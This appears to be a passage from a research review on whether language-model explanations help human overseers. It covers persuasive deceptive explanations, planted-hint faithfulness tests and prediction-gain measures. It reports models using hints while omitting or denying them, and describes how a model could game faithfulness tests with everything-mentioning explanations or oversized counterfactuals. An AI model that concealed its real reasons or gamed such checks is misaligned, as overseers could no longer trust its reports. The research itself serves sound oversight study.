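In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. With GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with no reasons, and most confident in those with long explanations. But the long explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons.

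The researchers made the model sound sure or unsure regardless of its actual confidence, which probably pushed both AUCs towards chance. Longer explanations contained more argument as well as more words, so people may have been responding to the argument rather than the length. The extra argument still did not help them tell which answers were right.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, for example where the model said "I am not sure" about an answer to which it had assigned a low probability. Here people's confidence was better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, presumably because they knew when to doubt the model but not what to answer instead.

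In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an explanation from that of the answer it accompanies. They asked 27 people to work out the missing panel in visual puzzles. People first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their own answer after each. The explanation was either text written by a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the picture that had influenced the AI.

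| | Before seeing the AI's answer | After the answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved people's accuracy without making them more confident. The explanation then made them more confident without making them more accurate.

### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

Researchers have also tested explanations written to defend a wrong answer. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), about half of the 1,192 participants judged news headlines and the rest judged trivia. They rated each statement from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received feedback from an AI system, and could then change their rating. The feedback was sometimes honest and sometimes deceptive. Some participants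 saw only a label, such as "This is TRUE", and others also saw a reason.

Deceptive explanations misled people more than wrong labels alone did. When the system labelled a false headline as true, people's belief in it rose by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. The effects were larger for true headlines. Labelling one as false lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding a deceptive explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

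Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may be because honest feedback often confirmed what people already believed, so the deceptive explanations weren't necessarily better arguments.

People did pay some attention to the reasoning. They believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation was logically invalid, meaning it could be true without the headline being true. An overseer can make the same check by asking whether the stated reason, if true, would support the conclusion. This check catches bad arguments but not false premises.

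The trivia part of the study deserves less weight. In one example, the paper treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that it is orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, asked 205 people to rate their trust in 40 answers from 1 to 7. Ten of the answers were right and came with valid explanations. The other 30 were wrong, and a language model had written persuasive explanations for them in various styles. After each rating, people said what they had mainly relied on. In about 65% of cases, they chose the explanation. Average trust in those cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, and the difference was not significant.

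These two averages make people look less discerning than they were. Someone who notices an error is likely to say that they relied on their own knowledge, which removes the case from the comparison. When people said this, their average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Across all cases, they trusted right answers about 0.37 points more than wrong ones. The study also had no group that saw answers without explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations increased trust.

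In the same paper, average trust on easy questions was 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. The most persuasive explanations generally combined a neutral tone with citations or statistics, while flattery and emotional language were usually less persuasive.

Together with the results of Steyvers and colleagues, this suggests that readers who can check an explanation's content use what they find, while those who can't have to judge it by visible features such as length, fluency and tone. Language models can produce these features equally well for right and wrong answers. Consistency is another such feature, and *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites evidence that people are more sensitive to the consistency of a model's responses than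 to their correctness. This account fits the evidence well, but these experiments did not test it directly by varying how easily people could check the same explanation.

### One explanation at a time, or side by side

People may notice a poor explanation only when they have a better one to compare it with. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters using AI assistants to choose headlines. The assistants were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and their responses came in 11 styles. Some responses justified the suggested headline in the ordinary way, while others gave a false justification because the researchers had told the model to do so.

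Participants first rated each response separately and tended to agree with the statement "I trust this assistant" for every style, with no significant differences between styles. They then ranked groups of responses by trustworthiness, and placed the deliberately false justifications significantly below the ordinary ones. Similarly, Greene's students recognised how general their personality profile was when asked about it.

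This finding is relevant to overseers because they usually see one explanation at a time. But a ranking forces people to express even a slight preference, and the participants made no decisions that depended on their trust. Headlines also have no single right answer. Sharma and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that the ordinary justifications reflected the model's reasoning. The study therefore shows that people can detect some deliberate falsehoods by comparing explanations, but it doesn't show that they can recognise faithful ones.

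Comparing two responses isn't always enough for people to identify the better one. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of responses to the same question. They had deliberately made one response in each pair worse by giving the model poor source material or none. People preferred the better response in only 84 of 300 comparisons, often favouring the weaker one because it seemed clearer or offered more practical advice. When the researchers added information about each response's quality, such as links to supporting passages or a warning that a response had "no traceable origin", people chose the better response in 165 comparisons.

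This is a large improvement, but the warnings were close to instructions on which response to choose, and people still followed them only 55% of the time. Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. The researchers also knew which responses were weak and made sure the warnings were truthful. An overseer can't assume that a model will attach such warnings to its own worst answers.

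### Explanations that gave people something to check

Explanations have helped people in several experiments, most of which gave people something they could compare with the question or with outside evidence. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes work by Chen and colleagues with two simpler AI systems, one that used tables of data and one that used text. Explanations that showed people similar examples improved their overall performance on both tasks, but highlighting the influential parts of the input did not. People can use examples to judge whether the new case resembles the old ones, while highlighting shows them what supposedly mattered but not whether it should have.

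The best result with a language model comes from Cohen and colleagues, who followed their visual puzzles with LSAT questions. They assigned 80 people to four groups of 20 and chose questions so that ChatGPT-5's answers were right 60% of the time. People who saw its explanations agreed with 89% of its right answers, compared with 63% for those who saw only the answers. They also replaced 48% of its wrong answers with the right one, compared with 28%. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 60% for the model and 48.5% for people who saw only its answers.

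An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. This may be why the explanations helped, but Cohen and colleagues did not test it. The puzzles also contained everything needed to solve them, and explanations did not help there, though an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had written them. Expert-written explanations from Bansal and colleagues' study helped much less than ChatGPT-5's, so being checkable in principle is evidently not enough. Even with the best explanations, people left more than half of the model's mistakes uncorrected.

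Explanations can also include arguments against an answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most of them. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people.

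| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. Every kind of explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones, and the full chain of thought widened it as much as the two-sided arguments did. The two-sided arguments produced the fewest accepted errors, which would matter most to an overseer when errors do serious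 harm. But each percentage rests on only about 100 judgments, so the fall from 54% to 47% could easily be due to chance.

In 83% of cases, people said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the full chain of thought. Yet a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written those arguments after R1 had answered. People also judged answers less accurately when they found the chain of thought helpful. In those cases, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

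Zhu and colleagues tested ways to make justifications more useful. Adding outside information helped raters detect errors, but rewriting the justifications in a different style or adding expressions of confidence did not. For mathematics, they compared a solution with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out inconsistencies. For factual questions, they added the results of external fact-checking. The findings suggest that new evidence improves a justification more than better wording does, but most of them come from AI models acting as raters, whose judgments agreed only moderately with those of students in a small validation study.

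Specific explanations can also help when people can immediately try them out. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) asked 213 people to adjust a simulated egg cooker until it produced a soft-boiled egg. An AI system recommended settings, and its explanations identified which ones to change and which to leave alone. People who saw explanations succeeded more often and needed fewer attempts, whether the explanation was a chart, a set of rules or ordinary sentences. They could test the advice within seconds by cooking another virtual egg. The study did not measure whether they could recognise bad advice.

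### From crowd workers to expert overseers

Most participants in these experiments were crowd workers or students judging unfamiliar questions with little at stake. Expert overseers should do better in some respects, because they have more relevant knowledge, more reason to be careful and, often, more time. In Fan and colleagues' study, people with a bachelor's or master's degree trusted wrong answers nearly 0.6 points less than right ones. The difference was only about 0.2 points among people with less education.

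Expertise doesn't fully protect people from bad advice, though. Sergeeva and colleagues cite a study in which about 28% of radiologists followed incorrect advice from a diagnostic system. People who think they know a subject well may even be easier to mislead. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who said they knew more about a headline's subject were more likely to believe it when it was false and came with a deceptive explanation.

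People who can already judge an answer may also gain little from an explanation. Zhu and colleagues tested 19 undergraduates who had passed a mathematics placement test. The students judged 84% of a model's solutions correctly when they saw only the answer and 81% when they also saw its justification. There is no sign that the justifications helped, and the difference of about four judgments is too small to be good evidence that they did harm.

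Errors are also likely to be rarer in an overseer's work than in these experiments. The models' answers were wrong 40% of the time in Cohen and colleagues' LSAT study, 50% in Palod and colleagues' and 75% in Fan and colleagues'. An overseer who has seen a model succeed many times in a row has less reason to expect a mistake. In Fan and colleagues' study, trust rose after a run of answers that people had found convincing.

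The biggest difference between these experiments and oversight is what people have to judge. Participants in most of the experiments judged whether an answer was right, which is easier for people who know the subject. Subject knowledge helps overseers much less when they judge a model's account of its own reasons, so an expert doing that is in much the same position as a crowd worker facing an unfamiliar exam problem.

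## Tests that change the input and check the stated reason

An overseer who can't judge a model's stated reasons by reading them can still test them, for example by repeating the supplier comparison in a fresh conversation without the preference for B. If the recommendation changes, the preference probably affected the original recommendation, and a faithful explanation of that recommendation should mention the preference. Many tests of faithfulness use this design. Researchers change something in the input, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation names what they changed.

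### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known version of the test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added cues to prompts, such as an expert's supposed opinion about the answer. These shifted the models' answers, but their chains of thought did not mention the cues.

In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. They planted six types of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation is not evidence of an honest one. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that denied seeing any hint while using it in their answers.

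Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each type of hint. All the hints for a given question pointed to the same wrong answer. One hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, and a third to unauthorised access to the answer key. Whenever a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model's chain of thought relied on the hint. A second classifier counted any matching keyword, such as "professor", as disclosure and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

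| Model | Disclosure rate, Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure rate, keywords first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81% | 72% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 63% | 75% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 61% | 67% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 57% | 80% |
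| QwQ-32B | 56% | 67% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |

The two columns differ partly because a chain of thought can mention a hint without admitting its influence. With the professor hint, the keyword classifier found disclosure in 97% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4 found it in only 54%. A chain of thought might note the professor's opinion and then argue for the same answer on other grounds. A keyword search would count this as disclosure, but the reader would still be unsure whether the opinion mattered.

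These percentages vary with the test and the classifier. DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 39% in Chen and colleagues' test and either 75% or 95% in Young's, depending on the classifier. Young's hints were also more explicit, which may have made models more likely to mention them.

An overseer who reads only the final answer will learn much less. In a rougher keyword count, about 88% of chains of thought acknowledged the hint, compared with 29% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the questions required only a single choice, so many final answers may have been too short to contain any reasons.

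Some of the apparent dishonesty may also be noise. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model can give different answers to the same prompt, and that removing a comma can change an answer. Young attributed every switch to the hinted answer to the hint. When Young only moved the target answer to the top of the list, models switched to it in about 3% of runs. When the hint was a supposed earlier answer, they switched in about 11%, and Claude Sonnet 4 classified only 36% of those cases as disclosing the hint. If the 3% reflects ordinary instability, roughly a quarter of those switches had nothing to do with the hint, so the models had no influence to disclose. An overseer running such a test should therefore repeat the unchanged prompt several times to see how often the answer varies.

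*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might prompt a model to reconsider an option, and the model might then find an argument for it that does decide the answer. An explanation that gave only this argument would be incomplete rather than false, but an overseer who wants to know whether users can sway the model would need to know about the hint's role.

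Planted hints produce evidence only when they change a model's answer. Mayne and colleagues expect stronger models to stop being swayed by hints, so they argue that the test will stop working. They call this the vanishing signal problem, and they quote Anthropic's statement about Claude Sonnet 4.5 that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

The open-weight models Young tested still switched to the hinted answer between 20% and 45% of the time, averaged across hint types. The model that switched most often, Qwen3.5-27B, answered 85% of the questions correctly without hints, while the least accurate model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, switched only 26% of the time. But these models were not the strongest available, and the hints were blunt. A model that ignores a professor's opinion in a quiz might still respond to something subtler, and the test could not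 detect this if no answers changed.

One way round the problem is to vary details that occur naturally. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of eight models making hiring, loan and university admission decisions. Gender, race, religion and fluency in Spanish influenced the decisions without appearing in the explanations. Mayne and colleagues also use natural variation, but measure prediction gain, which is how much better an observer predicts a model's behaviour with its explanation than without it.

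### Explanations that mention everything

A related test inserts single words. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) gave small language models pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. In one pair, the first sentence described a man in a black suit and the second read "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neither". When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit" in the second sentence, the answer became "contradiction", but the explanation was "A man is not a tall person." The researchers counted this explanation as unfaithful because it did not mention "blue".

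Atanasova and colleagues found at least one such failure for up to 59% of the items in a data set. They warned that passing the test does not prove that an explanation is faithful. Researchers were still using the test in 2026, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

The test also has a loophole, which *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out. A model that repeats its whole input as its explanation will always mention the inserted word, so it will never fail. A model choosing between suppliers could avoid failing in much the same way by replying, "I considered price, delivery, the warranty, each firm's record and your preference." Nobody could catch it leaving out a factor, even though the reply doesn't show which one mattered.

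Suppose an overseer reruns the supplier comparison ten times, inserting a different word each time, such as "local" or "award-winning", and asks the model to explain each answer. Three of the words change the recommendation. The simple test score is based only on those three runs and is the share of them in which the explanation mentions the inserted word. The table shows how five invented models would score.

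| Inserted words the explanations mention | Of the 3 that mattered | Of the 7 that didn't | Score on simple test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 3 | 7 | 100% | None |
| All but one that didn't matter | 3 | 6 | 100% | 0.22 |
| Two that mattered and one that didn't | 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.52 |
| One that mattered | 1 | 0 | 33% | 0.51 |
| Exactly the three that mattered | 3 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |

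The simple test gives a perfect score to the model that mentions everything and a lower score to the model in the third row, whose explanations are much more useful. For the model that mentions everything, a mention has a likelihood ratio of 1, because the model mentions words that mattered and words that didn't equally often. For the model in the third row, the ratio is 2/3 divided by 1/7, or about 4.7.

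### Correlating mention with effect

Siegel and colleagues' repair is to check whether explanations mention the words that mattered more often than the words that didn't. The last column of the table does this with a correlation. Let *a* be the number of words that mattered and appeared in the explanation, *b* the number that mattered but did not appear, *c* the number that appeared without mattering, and *d* the number that did neither. The correlation is:

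$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

For the third row, this is (2 × 6 − 1 × 1) divided by √(3 × 7 × 3 × 7), which is 11/21, or 0.52. The formula is undefined for the first row because the model mentions every word, so its mentions don't vary. Siegel and colleagues proved in 2025 that a model can score perfectly on the simple test even if its mentions have no connection with which words mattered. The expected correlation for such a model is no higher than 0.

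Siegel and colleagues' original version, from 2024, also measured how far each word shifted the model's probabilities. The simple test counts a word that raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51%, because the model's top answer changes, but ignores one that raises it from 1% to 49%. With two possible answers, these words would score 0.02 and 0.48 in the 2024 version.

The results for Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, depended heavily on the test. On commonsense questions, the model failed the simple test 24% of the time, its best result on any of the three data sets, but the correlation was only 0.08. The explanations were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned inserted words whether or not those words had mattered. On the sentence-pair task, the model failed the simple test more often (29%), but the correlation was higher, at 0.41.

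Readers could not have worked out from the explanations which words mattered. In an example from the 2025 paper, a model had to decide whether a text implied that a man was outdoors. The text described him sweeping the ground while another person entered a building. The model first gave a probability of 0.2% that he was outdoors. Changing "building" to "greyish building" raised the probability to 93.8%. The model explained that the man was sweeping the ground, "which implies he is outdoors". This explanation is plausible, but the original text also said that he was sweeping the ground.

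The correlation is also flawed because it favours short explanations. Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models and asked many of them for explanations ranging from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". Inserting random words rarely changed the answers. On one data set, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen 2.5 72B's answer. Mentioning a word that didn't matter therefore lowers the score more than leaving out a word that did.

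This effect can be strong. In the invented example, suppose the third model still mentions two thirds of the words that matter and one seventh of those that don't, but only one word in 100 matters instead of three in ten. The correlation falls from 0.52 to 0.15, although each mention is as informative as before. A model could also raise its score by giving shorter explanations, so it would be unfair to compare models by correlation alone when their explanations differ in length.

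To correct for this, Siegel and colleagues asked each model for explanations of several lengths and combined the results into an AUC, which is 0.5 when the words a model mentions are unrelated to the words that affected its answer. The AUC doesn't depend on how many words affect the answer, and models score higher if they can adjust how much they include. Larger models within each family scored higher, and faithfulness rose with accuracy on every measure in the study.

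That is encouraging, but the tasks involved everyday common sense, where a model has little incentive to hide how it reached an answer. The method also only searches for the inserted word, so it would count "the supplier being local is irrelevant" as mentioning "local" and would miss a synonym. If either of two reasons is enough to decide an answer, adding the second will change nothing, and the test will classify it as unimportant.

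*Walk the Talk?* (2025) avoids some of these problems by changing whole concepts instead of inserting words. It compares how much each concept affects the model's answers with how often the model's explanations imply that it does. However, when Mayne and colleagues applied this method to breast cancer records, some of the altered records made no medical sense.

### Asking for the smallest change

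An overseer can also ask the model for the smallest edit to the input that would flip its answer. The overseer then makes that edit in a fresh conversation and checks whether the answer flips.

Suppose a model predicts a high risk of heart disease for a patient whose systolic blood pressure is 135, and would predict a low risk at 110 or below. When asked what would change its prediction, the model answers "a blood pressure of 80". This is valid because the prediction does change at 80, but it would also be valid if the true boundary were 90 or 130, so the reader can't tell what the model would predict at 100 or 120. An answer of 110 would settle both cases. An answer of 120 would be just as specific but false, and rerunning the model once at 120 would show the error.

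A model can therefore appear reliable by proposing changes so large that they are almost certain to change the prediction. To catch this, the overseer needs to repeat the test with a value slightly closer to the original. Suppose the prediction changes once the value falls to 110. An answer of 110 passes this check because the prediction stays the same at 111, but an answer of 80 fails because the prediction also changes at 81.

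Models don't always produce valid changes even without this stricter check. In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The proposed changes often seemed plausible to people but did not always alter the model's answer. The researchers solved this by generating several candidates and keeping those that worked. An overseer could do the same, but the evidence would then come from rerunning the model on each changed input. The candidates are guesses, and finding a correct one among them doesn't show that the model could predict which one would work.

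Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested whether better prompts help. Ten models classified film reviews and pairs of sentences, then edited each text to reverse their own classification. In one prompt, the researchers only asked for the edit. In another, they kept the original classification in the conversation. In a guided prompt, they asked the model to list the words behind its classification and then change as few of them as possible. They measured how often the edit reversed the classification, how much of the original text remained, and how many of the edits were to words that people had marked as evidence. The table averages their figures over the 20 combinations of model and task.

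| Prompt | Edits that reversed the classification | Similarity to the original text (0 to 1) | Edits to words people had marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 62% | 0.75 | 40% |
| Conversation history | 65% | 0.76 | 43% |
| Guided | 63% | 0.80 | 46% |

The guided prompt made the edits smaller and closer to what a person would have changed, but these edits reversed the classification less often than edits made with the conversation history. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that guidance can make explanations more convincing and less faithful.

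Compared with the simple request, guidance slightly raised the average success rate but lowered it on both tasks for each of the three largest Qwen models. The largest model's success rate on film reviews fell from 94% to 83%. An overseer who judged the edits by eye would have preferred the guided ones in these cases too. Model size mattered much more than the prompt. Each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate.

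### Explanations or arguments

Sarkar proposes calling these statements "exoplanations" instead of explanations, to emphasise that they come from outside the process they appear to describe. He argues that if a user expects an explanation, presenting an exoplanation as one is a dark pattern, meaning a design that misleads users. He would have the model reply that "as a language model, I am incapable of explaining my own behaviour" and then offer arguments for and against its answer.

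The argument for the new name is that the word "explanation" implies something readers can't verify by reading the text. Nobody who read about the man sweeping the ground would have suspected the word "greyish", and calling the text an explanation gives readers even less reason to check. People who rely on such text may also stop examining the answer themselves.

Sarkar's disclaimer goes too far. Siegel and colleagues found that some explanations carry information about what influenced the model, and that how much they carry varies between models and tasks. A disclaimer attached to every explanation, however informative, would itself be vague.

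Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that the faithfulness of self-explanations is questionable, but say people can still evaluate them as arguments. A medical model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. The doctor can compare that evidence with the patient's records, whatever led the model to produce it. This fits Palod and colleagues' finding that people accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides, although that difference could have been due to chance.

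Herrewijnen and colleagues present no experiment. They also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", which seems to contradict their proposal, but whether it does depends on the decision. A buyer choosing a supplier can check the claim that A offers a longer warranty. If the claim is true, it is a good reason to choose A even if it played no part in the model's recommendation. An overseer deciding whether the model gives in to its users can't use the warranty this way and needs to rerun the comparison.

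## Tests of whether an explanation helps predict the model

Rerunning the supplier comparison with one change shows how the model responds to that change. An overseer can't rerun every case, so explanations are appealing partly because they might reveal what the model would do in cases nobody has run. If a model explains that it chose supplier A because A delivers within a week, a reader can predict that it would switch to B if A's delivery time rose to a month. An explanation like "I weighed several factors" gives the reader no basis for such a prediction.

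Several research groups have turned this difference into a test. An observer predicts how the model will answer a question, both with and without seeing the model's explanation. The improvement in accuracy from seeing the explanation is called the prediction gain. The observer, or predictor, can be a person, but researchers usually use another language model because the tests need thousands of predictions.

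### Explanations that give away the answer

In the simplest version of the test, the predictor reads an explanation and guesses the answer it came with. "Supplier A is the better choice" would do well on this test because it reveals the model's recommendation, even though it gives no reason for it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this problem leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They estimated that human-written explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time in a set of commonsense questions, and about 97% of the time when the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

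To correct for leakage, they had a small language model guess each answer three times: from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If the explanation alone was enough, they classified it as leaking. They then worked out the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and gave the two results equal weight:

$$\text{corrected gain} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(G_{\text{leaking}} + G_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

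Each *G* is the predictor's accuracy with the question and the explanation, minus its accuracy with the question alone.

Before the correction, the predictor was right on 92% of the commonsense questions with explanations from one of the models tested and 90% with human-written ones. After it, the human explanations had a gain of 14.7 points, while the model's had no detectable gain (−1.3 points, with a margin of error of about 4). Crowd workers who rated the explanations tended to prefer those that gave away the answer, and their ratings did not track the gain.

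A vague explanation that doesn't hint at the answer adds no useful information to the question, so its gain should be close to zero. The correction is less effective against an explanation that merely restates the answer, which still raises the score within the leaking group whenever the question alone was not enough to predict the answer. Equal weighting only limits this effect to half of the total score.

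### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) reduced the problem by using different questions from the one the model had explained. If a model says that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. In a real example, GPT-4 said that it was hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. Asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. The explanation was coherent and factually sound, but it gave readers the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would answer related questions.

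For each explanation, language models wrote several related questions. Judges then decided what answer the explanation implied for each one, and the researchers discarded any question for which it implied none. They scored the explanation on the questions that remained:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{questions the model answers as the explanation implies}}{\text{questions for which the explanation implies an answer}}$$

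$$\text{generality} = 1 - \text{average similarity between two of these questions}$$

An explanation about what all people eat would be more general than one about what Muslims eat, because it has implications for a wider variety of questions.

Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77% to 84% on yes-or-no questions about general knowledge when people were the judges. As a check, Chen and colleagues made the models justify answers the models had rejected, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. Precision was almost unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation (a correlation of about 0.02), so the researchers warn that training models to produce explanations people like may not make those explanations more precise.

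Precision does not penalise vagueness. If an explanation implies no answer to any of the related questions, the researchers discard them all and its precision is undefined. If it implies answers only to questions almost identical to the original, its precision may be perfect. Generality would reveal this narrowness, but a false explanation can also be very general, so an overseer would need both scores. The study also had no condition without explanations. On yes-or-no questions, a predictor with common sense might often be right without them, so a precision of 80% doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

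Vagueness is an even bigger problem when the model's outputs are free text, because an explanation can be compatible with many possible outputs. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) counts a prediction as right if the model's output is among those the explanation led the reader to expect. A vague explanation rules out almost no outputs, so predictions based on it would almost always count as right under this rule alone. The paper therefore counts only inputs for which the explanation narrows the reader's expectations.

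### Accuracy with and without the explanation

Like Chen and colleagues, Mayne and colleagues asked about related cases, but they also measured how well predictors performed without the explanation. They took records about patients, employees, bank customers and incomes from six public data sets (the employee records were synthetic) and added a set of dilemmas for self-driving cars. They drew 1,000 pairs of similar cases from each of the seven sources. The records in a pair differed in at most two details, such as a patient's age and cholesterol level.

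Each of 18 models answered a question about the first case, such as whether the patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five models, including four of the 18, acted as predictors. Each predictor was given both cases and the original model's answer to the first, and predicted that model's answer to the second, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers compared both predictions with the model's actual answer.

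A predictor that is already right 90% of the time has less room to improve than one that is right 60% of the time. The researchers therefore divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If explanations raise predictors' accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the normalized gain is 0.30. Over 1,000 predictions, errors would fall from 300 to 210. A normalized gain of 1 means that predictors got every prediction right with the explanations, and a negative gain means that they did better without them.

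The supplier case shows how this differs from precision. In the invented figures below, a predictor guesses what the model will recommend in ten further comparisons and gets seven right without an explanation.

| The model's explanation | Comparisons for which it implies an answer | Precision | Correct predictions out of 10 | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I weighed several factors" | 0 | Undefined | 7 | 0 |
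| "A beat B on every point" | 2 | 100% | 7 | 0 |
| "I chose the faster delivery" (usually its reason) | 10 | 90% | 9 | 0.67 |
| "I chose the local firm" (not its reason) | 10 | 40% | 4 | −1.00 |

The explanation "A beat B on every point" has perfect precision because it implies an answer only when one supplier is better in every respect. The predictor would have got those two comparisons right without it, so the gain is zero.

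Explanations improved the predictors' average accuracy for all 18 models. The normalized gain ranged from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The table shows six of the models for which the researchers also reported how often all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All five predictors wrong |
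|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only part of the shortfall. Qwen 3 32B sometimes gave different answers to the same question, but a predictor that always knew its most common answer would still have reached a normalized gain of 77.8%. The explanations that the Qwen 3 models wrote for users helped predictors more than the models' chains of thought did, although the explanations averaged 135 words and the chains of thought averaged 722.

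The researchers call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. This happened in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The label is a little too strong, because it also covers cases where the predictors would have been wrong even without the explanation.

Some of these explanations were clearly misleading. In the dilemma where GPT-5.2 refused to swerve into four women and then swerved into four men, Claude Opus 4.5 also cited a principle of inaction and then broke it. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000 a year, and gave her job as a manager as the main reason. It made the opposite prediction about a Black, divorced woman whose description was otherwise the same. The explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, but because both changed, the example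 can't show which one mattered.

Gains differed widely between subjects. The average normalized gain was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the driving dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B's explanations of its moral choices had a normalized gain of −30.4%, so predictors would have done better to ignore them. An overseer who finds a model's explanations informative on medical records therefore shouldn't assume they are equally informative on moral choices.

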